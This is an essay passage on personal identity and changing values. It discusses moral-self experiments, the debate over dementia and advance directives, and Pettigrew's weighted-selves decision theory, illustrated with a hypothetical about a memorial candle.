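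The result seems robust. FORRT's *The essential moral self*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records that Feldman and Wong successfully replicated it in 2025. But 4.8 is less than a point above the neutral middle of the scale, so even when Jim had no conscience, people were on average only mildly inclined to deny that he was Jim.

Strohminger and Nichols (2015) then moved from imaginary patients to real ones by surveying 248 relatives and friends, mostly spouses, of people with one of three diseases. Frontotemporal dementia often damages moral behaviour, Alzheimer's disease typically damages memory, and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) mainly affects movement. Respondents rated from 1 to 5 how far the patient was "still the same person underneath". The average rating was 3.0 for frontotemporal dementia, 3.4 for Alzheimer's and 4.2 for ALS, although the three illnesses disrupted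 daily life about equally. When the researchers modelled the symptoms together, moral change was by far the best predictor of a loss of identity (a standardised coefficient of 0.73). Difficulty with language had a small effect (0.15), and memory loss had no measurable effect.

The same respondents rated both the moral change and the loss of identity, so a wife who felt that her husband had become a stranger may have judged his morals more harshly. Still, it is striking that people who live with a severely forgetful family member apparently don't share Locke's view that memory is central to identity.

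It also matters whether a moral change is for the better. Participants thought that a pill removing someone's psychopathy would change her by 74%, and that one removing her empathy would change her by 64%. Becoming good can therefore seem to alter a person at least as much as becoming bad, but the two traits differ in too many ways for a fair test. According to *Investigating the Moral Self*, an experiment that Prinz and Nichols published in 2016 found that moral improvement and moral decline both disrupt identity more than memory loss does. Kevin Tobia made a closer comparison in 2015. Some of his participants read about a kind man who became cruel after an accident, and others about a cruel man who became kind. They were more likely to say that he was no longer the same person if he had become cruel. These findings are compatible, since moral improvement can disrupt identity more than memory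 loss does but less than moral decline does. They also fit the belief, familiar from research on the "true self", that people are good deep down.

None of this shows when a person has ceased to exist, and Strohminger and Nichols say that they are describing what people think, not doing metaphysics. "He isn't the same person" can mean that someone's character has changed or that one person has replaced another, and people who say it of Jim after he becomes cruel presumably don't think that he has died. The preference for improvement is another reason to doubt that these judgments are a good guide to survival. If a kind man becoming cruel and a cruel man becoming kind are changes of the same size, it is hard to believe that only one of them ends a life. The judgments also vary between people, and those with more psychopathic traits give morality less weight, or no special weight at all.

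Identity may be partly a matter of convention, as it is with clubs. If so, what people say is relevant, but as evidence of how they use the word. The experiments may be better evidence of what people care about in survival. Parfit thought that this depends on how much they value the surviving features as well as on how many there are, and someone who thinks like this will dread becoming cruel more than becoming kind. The experiments mostly concern people who lose something, and they don't test a change like Ana's, in which someone keeps her old concerns and gains another.

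### Contented patients and their former values

Dementia can take away a value that someone held all her life without persuading her that it was mistaken. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a real patient with Alzheimer's who seemed remarkably happy. He imagined that, years earlier, she had signed a document refusing life-saving treatment if she ever developed dementia. Dworkin distinguished her experiential interests, which concern having pleasant experiences and avoiding unpleasant ones, from her critical interests, which concern what she thinks makes a life good, such as achievement, loyalty or dignity. Margo no longer had a view of her life as a whole, so Dworkin thought that her critical interests still depended on the view she used to have, and he would have followed the document.

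Rebecca Dresser objected that we should consider the patient as she is now. She argued that someone's interests depend on her present abilities, so dignity and privacy can't affect the well-being of a patient who no longer has any understanding of them. Healthy people may also be wrong about what life with dementia will be like. Dresser has suggested that a severely demented patient may not be the same person who signed the advance directive, in which case following it would impose one person's values on another.

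Agnieszka Jaworska accepted part of Dworkin's approach but thought he turned to patients' past values too soon. Many patients who can't assess their whole lives still value particular things, take pride in them, and can say what is good about them. In her view, we should treat such a patient like anyone else whose values have changed. She later argued that it is enough for the patient to still *care* steadily about something.

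Franklin-Hall (2024), in *Remaining True to Ourselves*, thinks Dworkin and Jaworska are both wrong to choose between a patient's whole past outlook and her whole present one. In one of his examples, Ms Bell always wanted to keep her heirlooms in the family. Now that she has dementia, she happily gives them away to neighbours. Suppose that at 85 she still cares about pleasing people, but at 88 she cares about nothing. Jaworska's view then implausibly implies that keeping the heirlooms is not in her interest at 85 but is in her interest again at 88.

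Franklin-Hall proposes that we ask, for each value separately, whether the person is answerable for losing it. Most people who drop a value can still understand what they once saw in it, so it makes sense to ask them why they changed their minds, even if they simply let the value fade, and we should respect their latest view. But if a disease has destroyed someone's ability to understand the value, she hasn't revised it. The value remains her last real judgement on the matter, and Franklin-Hall calls the interest that rests on it an enduring interest. He thinks this is how we ordinarily talk. If a devoted grandmother no longer recognised her grandchildren, her family wouldn't say that she had changed her mind about how much they mattered.

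The patient's present concerns still count. Where they conflict with an enduring interest, Franklin-Hall suggests we imagine her as she was before her illness, but fully informed and sympathetic to what she cares about now, and ask what she would want if she were about to take her present self's place. He offers this as a theory of what is good for patients, not of everything we ought to do. He accepts that acting on an enduring interest may sometimes hurt someone too much to be justified.

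### Ana at 80

Suppose Ana develops dementia. At 80 she no longer remembers her brother and can't understand why anyone would light a candle for the dead. She enjoys the garden and likes her nurses. Ben still lights his candle every year. Would it be worse for her if he stopped?

This case lacks most of the complications of the others. Following Margo's document might deprive her of a happy life. Other people can see Ms Bell giving away the silver, and she enjoys doing it. Ben's candle neither burdens Ana nor gives her pleasure, and if he stopped she would feel no loss. More importantly, all of this was just as true when she was 45, and only her attitude has changed since. She never experienced the candle, so nobody can say that it stopped mattering because she became unable to experience it.

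We can suppose that the candle was one of Ana's critical interests at 45, because she sees herself as one of the people who keep her brother's memory, much as Ms Bell saw herself as part of a family. Not everyone will agree that this interest was her *own*.

| View | Is the candle good for Ana at 45? | Is it good for her at 80? |
|---|---|---|
| Experience requirement | No | No |
| She must be disposed to welcome it at the time | Yes | No |
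| Jaworska | Yes | Not while she still cares about other things |
| Dworkin | Yes | Yes, if she has lost her sense of her life as a whole |
| Franklin-Hall | Yes | Yes |

Hawkins has defended a view close to the second row. She holds that something can benefit a person who doesn't know about it, but only if that person would respond well to it at the time if she did know. Franklin-Hall tests this with the case of Jay, who wrote to his estranged daughter asking her to forgive him. She rings to say that she does, but Jay is so ill that the message merely annoys him, and he dies without recovering. Franklin-Hall thinks his daughter's forgiveness was still good for Jay, because his annoyance wasn't his real view. He adds that once we look for someone's real view rather than her reaction at the time, it is only "a short step" to the values that a patient with dementia never gave up.

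Ana's case is different from Jay's. Jay still wanted to be forgiven, and a good night's sleep might have let him feel it, but sleep wouldn't bring back Ana's concern for the candle. Hawkins could accept that passing moods don't count and still say that Ana, at 80, has no attitude left for the candle to fulfil. Franklin-Hall would reply that Ana held this value for decades and never decided against it. That seems a reason to treat the value as hers, though it wouldn't persuade somebody who thinks only present attitudes matter.

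Parfit's account raises a difficulty for enduring interests, because the case for them is clearest when a patient can no longer understand her old value at all, and by then she may have few links of any kind with the woman who held it. Franklin-Hall notes that we could accept enduring interests but give them less weight as the links weaken. Ben's candle might then still be good for Ana at 80, but only slightly.

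If Ana had instead decided at 60, with a clear head, that candles for the dead were mawkish, Franklin-Hall would say that she had revised her value and that Ben could stop without harming her interests. The same goes for the Russian, who can remember why he wanted to give the land away and can explain why he no longer does. His old ideals therefore don't determine what is good for him in middle age. His wife may still feel bound by her promise, but she can't defend keeping it by saying it serves his real interests.

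## Choosing for a self with different values

Suppose Ben's landlord is about to ban open flames in the building because the insurance costs more without a ban. Ana, who is 45 and knows the landlord slightly, could pay the difference if he agreed to tell nobody. The landlord has never heard of the candle, so she would still not find out whether Ben lights it. The money would come out of savings she began at 25, when she said unseen kindness made no difference to her. She will need those savings at 65, when she may think the same again.

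### Desires a person no longer has

In Part Two of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit recalls that what he most wanted when he was young was to be a poet, whether or not he would still want it later. He has since lost the desire, and he asks whether it gives him any reason to write poems now. The example is awkward for people who think a rational person cares equally about every part of her life. They tell the young to provide for the desires they will have in old age because timing makes no difference, so they have to explain why past desires should not count.

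Richard Brandt thought past desires count for nothing. He wrote in 1992 that it would be strange for someone to decide what to do based partly on what he wanted ten years ago.

Parfit's example doesn't test this claim very well. Writing poems without wanting to would be tedious, take up his mornings and probably produce bad poems, and any of these could explain why he seems to have no reason to do it. An example with an unobserved object can avoid these complications. Suppose Ana has paid the landlord in advance but at 65 no longer cares about the candle, and he asks whether to continue the arrangement. Continuing would cost her nothing more, and her experience would be the same either way, so if her old desire gives her any reason at all, this case should reveal it. Many people would probably continue, though perhaps for Ben's sake or her brother's. If Ana now thinks the candle does neither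 of them any good, her old desire may still break a tie, but it is hard to believe that it could justify much expense.

Dale Dorsey has argued that when someone fulfils a desire she used to have, the benefit falls when she had the desire. On this view, Ana at 65 could make her life at 45 go better by leaving the arrangement alone. Those who accept the experience requirement will deny this, since nothing she does at 65 can affect what she felt at 45.

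The young Ana's position is different because she neither wanted Ben to light the candle nor opposed it. Her complaint would be about the money.

In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) argues against Brandt's view that past values count for nothing, but rejects one popular counterexample to it. Bill has been an atheist all his life and has wanted to face death without religious comfort. On his deathbed he is terrified and wants a priest. On Brandt's view he should send for one, which many people find hard to accept. Pettigrew suspects that Bill's values haven't changed, and that terror is tempting him to act against them. Brenda, by contrast, finds God in front of Michelangelo's *Pietà* and is fatally injured in a car accident on the way home. Few of us would object if she asked for a priest, although she was an atheist until that week.

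Pettigrew prefers the case of Blandine, who always wanted to be a musician but suddenly finds she would rather study physics. Her younger selves gave up evenings with friends to study, and thanks to them she now has a university place. He compares her with Roshni, whose late grandmother gave up painting and country walks to educate her, and silently hoped she would go to university. Roshni could reasonably let that hope tip a close decision. Pettigrew thinks Blandine may let her younger selves' hopes count in the same way, and that people who have justly benefited from such sacrifices are sometimes obliged to do so.

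One might object that Roshni's grandmother never gave up her hope, whereas Blandine has given up hers. Pettigrew replies that if we think of a person as a group of successive selves, Blandine's earlier selves also ceased to exist with their values intact. This reply won't persuade anyone who thinks, as Korsgaard does, that one continuing agent can change her own mind.

The young Ana may have a claim of this kind, since she earned some of the money. But Pettigrew counts an action as a sacrifice only if the person doesn't expect repayment and wouldn't receive any even if all her intentions succeeded. Ana made a sacrifice if she saved at 25 so that her older self could choose freely. But if she saved to buy a house by the sea, she made an investment, and her older self owes her nothing. So the more firmly she had decided how to spend the money, the weaker her claim is. Pettigrew needs the condition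 to exclude people who do favours to put others in their debt, but a person seems less likely to do that to her own future self.

### What a person can't foresee

L. A. Paul's 2014 book *Transformative Experience* is about deciding whether to have an experience that could change what one knows or values. An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches someone what it is like and she could not have learned this any other way. Tasting Vegemite, a salty yeast spread, for the first time is a small example. An experience is personally transformative if it changes what she values. Becoming a parent may be both. Paul argues that someone facing such an experience can't simply consult her current preferences, because she doesn't know how much she would value the outcome and her preferences may be different afterwards.

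In *Transformative experience and decision theory*, Pettigrew responds to the first difficulty by arguing that a person can treat her own future utilities like any other unknown fact. If 70% of parents in a survey value parenthood highly, she might be 70% confident that she would too. Paul objects that this is inauthentic, since she would be living by other people's reports and not her own view of her life. Pettigrew answers that the person is using the reports as evidence about herself. She would stop relying on the reports if she learned that the parents in the survey differed from her in everything else they cared about.

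Ana mostly avoids this difficulty with the candle. She will never experience Ben lighting it, so she doesn't need to have an experience before she can evaluate it. But she can't foresee the rest of her life at 65, including how much she will miss the money, and by then she may have lost interest in candles.

Krister Bykvist discussed a sharper version of the second difficulty in 2006. Someone knows that if she marries she will wish she were single, and that if she stays single she will wish she were married. Bykvist argued that what she ought to do doesn't depend on how she would have felt about a life had she never led it, and that we should instead compare her attitude to marriage as a wife with her attitude to single life as a single woman. This excludes attitudes that Ana would have had only on the path she doesn't take, but not the young Ana's attitudes, which she really had whatever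 Ana does now.

### Solutions that Pettigrew rejects

In his book, Pettigrew considers three ways of denying that Ana has to choose between sets of values.

Perhaps Ana's underlying want stays the same and only her circumstances change. Someone who likes lemon sorbet on Mondays and chocolate ice cream on Fridays wants a pleasant taste all week, so on Monday she should order chocolate for Friday. Similarly, we could say that Ana always wants whatever she approves of at the time, and add up how far she gets it at each moment. Pettigrew objects that a writer called Chinara might badly want to have written a novel, although she knows she will lose this wish as soon as she finishes. She would never get what she wanted while she still wanted it, but it is surely not irrational for her to write the novel. Ana would be in much the same position if she paid now for candles that Ben will light when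 she is 70. The proposal also makes values too easy to abandon. If Ana could train herself to adore some cheap hobby, she would have to give up the candle whenever the hobby satisfied her more.

Ana might instead ask which preferences she would prefer to have. Ullmann-Margalit suggested something close to this. But when people's preferences change, their preferences about those preferences often change too. At 45 Ana is glad that she cares about the candle, and at 65 she may be glad that she no longer does. Pettigrew also sees no reason why a preference about preferences should always win. A woman who loves reality television but wishes she loved Handel could resolve the conflict by learning to like Handel or by forgiving herself for liking reality television.

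Finally, a change in values might be a change in beliefs about what is objectively valuable. Ana would then need only her present beliefs, provided they take account of what she expects to learn. If she thought she would be wiser at 65, she should already defer to the opinion she expects to hold then. She needn't defer to an opinion that she will hold only because she is tired, just as someone who has eaten magic mushrooms needn't conclude that she will float in outer space because she expects to believe it. Pettigrew rejects this approach because it requires too many objective facts, such as exactly how much better it is to study physics than to play in a band. A realist such as Kirwin, who thinks that people see different parts of what is valuable, needn't believe in such precise facts.

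### Adding up the selves

Pettigrew's own solution is to treat a person's past, present and future selves as a group that has to reach a decision together. If *U*i(*s*) is the utility that self *i* gives to a state of affairs *s*, and *α*i is the weight of that self, the group's utility is

*U*(*s*) = *α*1*U*1(*s*) + *α*2*U*2(*s*) + … + *α*n*U*n(*s*),

where the weights add up to 1. The person then chooses the option with the highest expected utility, using the probabilities she accepts now. She doesn't average her beliefs in the same way because all her selves want their beliefs to be true, so none of them can complain if she uses her best-informed ones. They don't share a single aim in what they value, and a self whose utilities she ignored would have a complaint.

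The following invented scores illustrate the method. They account for the cost and Ana's uncertainty about whether Ben lights the candle, and are based on the assumption that she will have lost interest in it by age 65.

| | Ana at 25 | Ana at 45 | Ana at 65 | Weights 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | Weights 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She pays | 0 | 10 | 2 | 5.6 | 4.0 |
| She doesn't pay | 4 | 4 | 6 | 4.6 | 5.0 |

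With the first set of weights Ana should pay, and with the second she should keep her money. Paying raises the score by 6 for her present self, at 45, and lowers it by 4 for each of her past and future selves. If *α* is the weight of her present self, she should pay when 6*α* is greater than 4(1 − *α*), which is when *α* is more than 0.4. How she divides the rest between past and future makes no difference. If Brandt is right and the young Ana deserves no weight, then under the second set she should still keep her money unless she gives at least half of the young woman's 0.2 to her present self (exactly half produces a tie).

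The result can also depend on how finely we describe the options. In one of Pettigrew's examples, he is deciding whether to adopt a child called Sophie. Not adopting scores 1. Adopting scores 2 if the description leaves out Sophie's temperament, but 0 if it includes whether she is an introvert or an extrovert, because his later selves would care about this in different ways as they came to know her. Pettigrew proposes including every detail that any of the selves cares about. So Ana must distinguish a candle lit in remembrance from one lit during a power cut, although at 25 she would have thought the distinction pointless.

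### Putting different selves on one scale

The weighted sum makes sense only if a score of 6 means the same at 65 as at 45. Utilities, like temperatures, can be given on different scales. If we tripled the older Ana's scores, to 6 for paying and 18 for not paying, they would represent her preferences just as accurately. But with the first set of weights, paying would then score 6.8 and not paying 8.2, so the answer would change to not paying.

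One way to fix the scale is to assign 0 to each self's worst outcome and 1 to her best. Pettigrew objects that a man could then raise the value of everything he has by imagining a new worst outcome. John Harsanyi suggested imagining oneself as other people and asking whether it would be better to be this person in one situation or that person in another. Ana could try this with her older self, but if Paul is right about transformative experiences, she may be unable to imagine being that woman well enough.

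Jacob Ross proposed handling uncertainty between moral theories by finding two outcomes on which all the theories agree. Ana may expect to like chocolate ice cream as much at 65 as she does now, but this doesn't give her an outcome she values equally at both ages, because she will eat it in a life where the candle is either lit or not, and her attitude to that whole life will have changed. Pettigrew therefore requires only that a person judge that the change in how much she values one outcome equals the gap between how much she values two outcomes at a single time.

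For example, suppose that at 45 Ana values an anniversary with a visit from Ben 8 points more than one without. If she judges that paying for the candle will matter less to her at 65 by the same amount, the score for paying must fall from 10 to 2. A similar judgement about not paying fixes the rest of the scale. A woman of 65 who remembered being 45 could perhaps make these judgements, but Ana has to make them at 45.

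A different problem is that the young Ana may never have had the preferences that the 0 and the 4 in the table describe. As Strohmaier and Messerli note, it seems unlikely that anybody has a definite preference between every two things we could ask them to compare.

### Who deserves how much weight?

Equal weights have an ugly consequence, though they might seem fair. Somebody living under an oppressive government could either resist it or teach herself to like it. If learning to like it would make her later selves contented enough, that choice would give the higher sum, even when resistance would have succeeded.

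Pettigrew proposes giving more weight to selves who are more closely connected, in Parfit's sense, to the present one. Besides shared memories and beliefs, he counts sacrifices and similar values as connections. When he compares the selves' values, he considers only outcomes possible in the decision at hand.

In Ana's case these considerations conflict. The woman of 65 will probably share most of Ana's memories, friends and habits, which is a reason to give her a good deal of weight. But the payment concerns the one thing they disagree about. If we look only at that, the older woman's values are far from Ana's, and she deserves less weight.

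Another risk is parochialism. In the earlier paper, Pettigrew worried that someone might reject parenthood for a bad reason if she gave little weight to her future self as a parent merely because that self would value different things. Ana would have made a similar mistake if, at 25, she had given no weight to her 45-year-old self because that self cared about candles.

Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew’s Choosing for Changing Selves*, argues that Pettigrew's theory gives people little practical guidance. Rationality requires only that the weights add up to 1, so Ana can justify either choice. Burri discusses Fernando, who could sign an irrevocable agreement to give a tenth of his pension to charity, although he knows that in retirement he would rather spend it on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew thinks he should sign, because his present self is closer to him than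 his retired self. In Burri's reversed case, Fernanda would like to spend the money on portraits but knows that in retirement she will prefer to give it away. By the same reasoning, she should commit herself to buying the portraits. Burri finds it at least reasonable to give more weight to the retired Fernanda because her values are morally better.

Pettigrew could add a rule that better values deserve more weight. Burri argues that he could add almost any other reasonable rule too, so the formula itself determines little. She still recommends the book, because she doubts that decision theory can do much better. A rule about better values would be hard for Ana to apply, because a comfortable old age is a respectable thing to want. Her decision is closer to the version in Pettigrew's 2018 draft, where the retired Fernando wants to leave the money to his children and it is much less obvious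 that charity is the better choice.

The formula still helps show where people disagree. If Ana's cousin thinks she shouldn't pay, they can find out whether he gives her present self less than 0.4 or is using different scores.

### Changing one's own values on purpose

Ana could also avoid the expense by trying to stop caring about the candle. But, like Gandhi with the murder pill, she has a reason to refuse. If she stopped caring, she would let the landlord impose his ban, which she now wants to prevent.

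In the early 1990s, Duncan MacIntosh argued that it can be rational to give up a preference when this is the only way to get what one wants. He answered the objection that bringing something about is pointless if one will no longer want it when it comes. He said that rational choice aims for what one wants now to exist eventually, even if one has stopped wanting it by then.

This argument works well for things the person will never observe. Suppose Ana is so curious about the candle that she will sooner or later ask Ben about it, and her question would embarrass him into stopping. A hypnotist could permanently remove her interest. If she first paid the landlord and then saw the hypnotist, Ben could go on lighting his candle in peace. If she had arranged a holiday or a concert for herself and then had her interest in it removed, we would feel she had cheated herself, because she would no longer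 enjoy it. But she was never going to experience the candle, so she loses only her caring about it. That may be a real loss if she thinks caring about it is part of being a good sister.

People sometimes have a gentler reason for changing themselves. Pettigrew describes Giang, who values seriousness above everything but would like to value frivolity a little more. If he spends time with his friend Gail, he will probably pick up some of her tastes. His plan seems sensible because he already has reasons to welcome the result. Ana would need a similar reason to rid herself of her concern, such as a wish to stop dwelling on the dead. If her only reason were that indifference is easier, we might doubt how much she had cared.

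### Binding the woman of 65

Ana could pay the landlord year by year, or give him a lump sum now for the next thirty years. If she pays yearly, she expects to stop at 65, and the lump sum would take that choice away from her older self.

In *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2021) introduces such choices with an example of temptation. Someone wants to spend five minutes on social media, but knows that once she logs on she will want to stay for half an hour. A "sophisticated" chooser predicts this and doesn't log on. She can do better by installing an app that logs her off after five minutes, if it doesn't cost too much. A "resolute" chooser would plan to log off after five minutes and keep to the plan. Pettigrew objects that if people always had to keep to their best earlier plan, anyone who had planned their whole life could never act on a new preference.

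We readily side with the person at one o'clock because her preference returns as soon as she logs off. Ana's interest in the candle might never return, so her case for the lump sum depends on the weight she gives her present self, not on a claim that her older self would be weak-willed.

Someone whose values change can also waste money by paying for a choice and later paying to reverse it. At 45 Ana might pay a fee to extend the arrangement, and at 65 pay another to cancel the extension. Pettigrew accepts that such a person is open to exploitation but denies that this makes her irrational.

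Many philosophers think that taking away an option someone would have chosen reduces her autonomy. If each self has its own autonomy, the lump sum reduces that of the woman of 65. If autonomy belongs to the whole person, Ana is only directing her own life. Pettigrew raises this problem without claiming to solve it. He also asks when a person must endorse her preferences to count as autonomous. An addict may qualify if she only has to endorse her preferences while she has them, but many contented parents may not if they must have endorsed theirs beforehand.

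Later approval is no more reliable as a test when other people influence the choice. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed judging "nudges", which influence a choice without removing any option, by whether they leave people better off "as judged by themselves". Pettigrew imagines a government that uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to make him adopt a child. He comes to love the child and is grateful, but the government has hardly respected his autonomy.

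Ana seems entitled to bind herself if the sum is modest. At 65 she would be a little poorer, but she wouldn't have to do anything or pretend to feel anything. A binding promise to clear the neighbouring grave every spring until she is 80 would be much harder to justify, because she would have to go out in the cold for a concern she no longer had. Since Ana will never learn whether the money does any good, she should also ask the landlord to refund what remains if Ben moves out.
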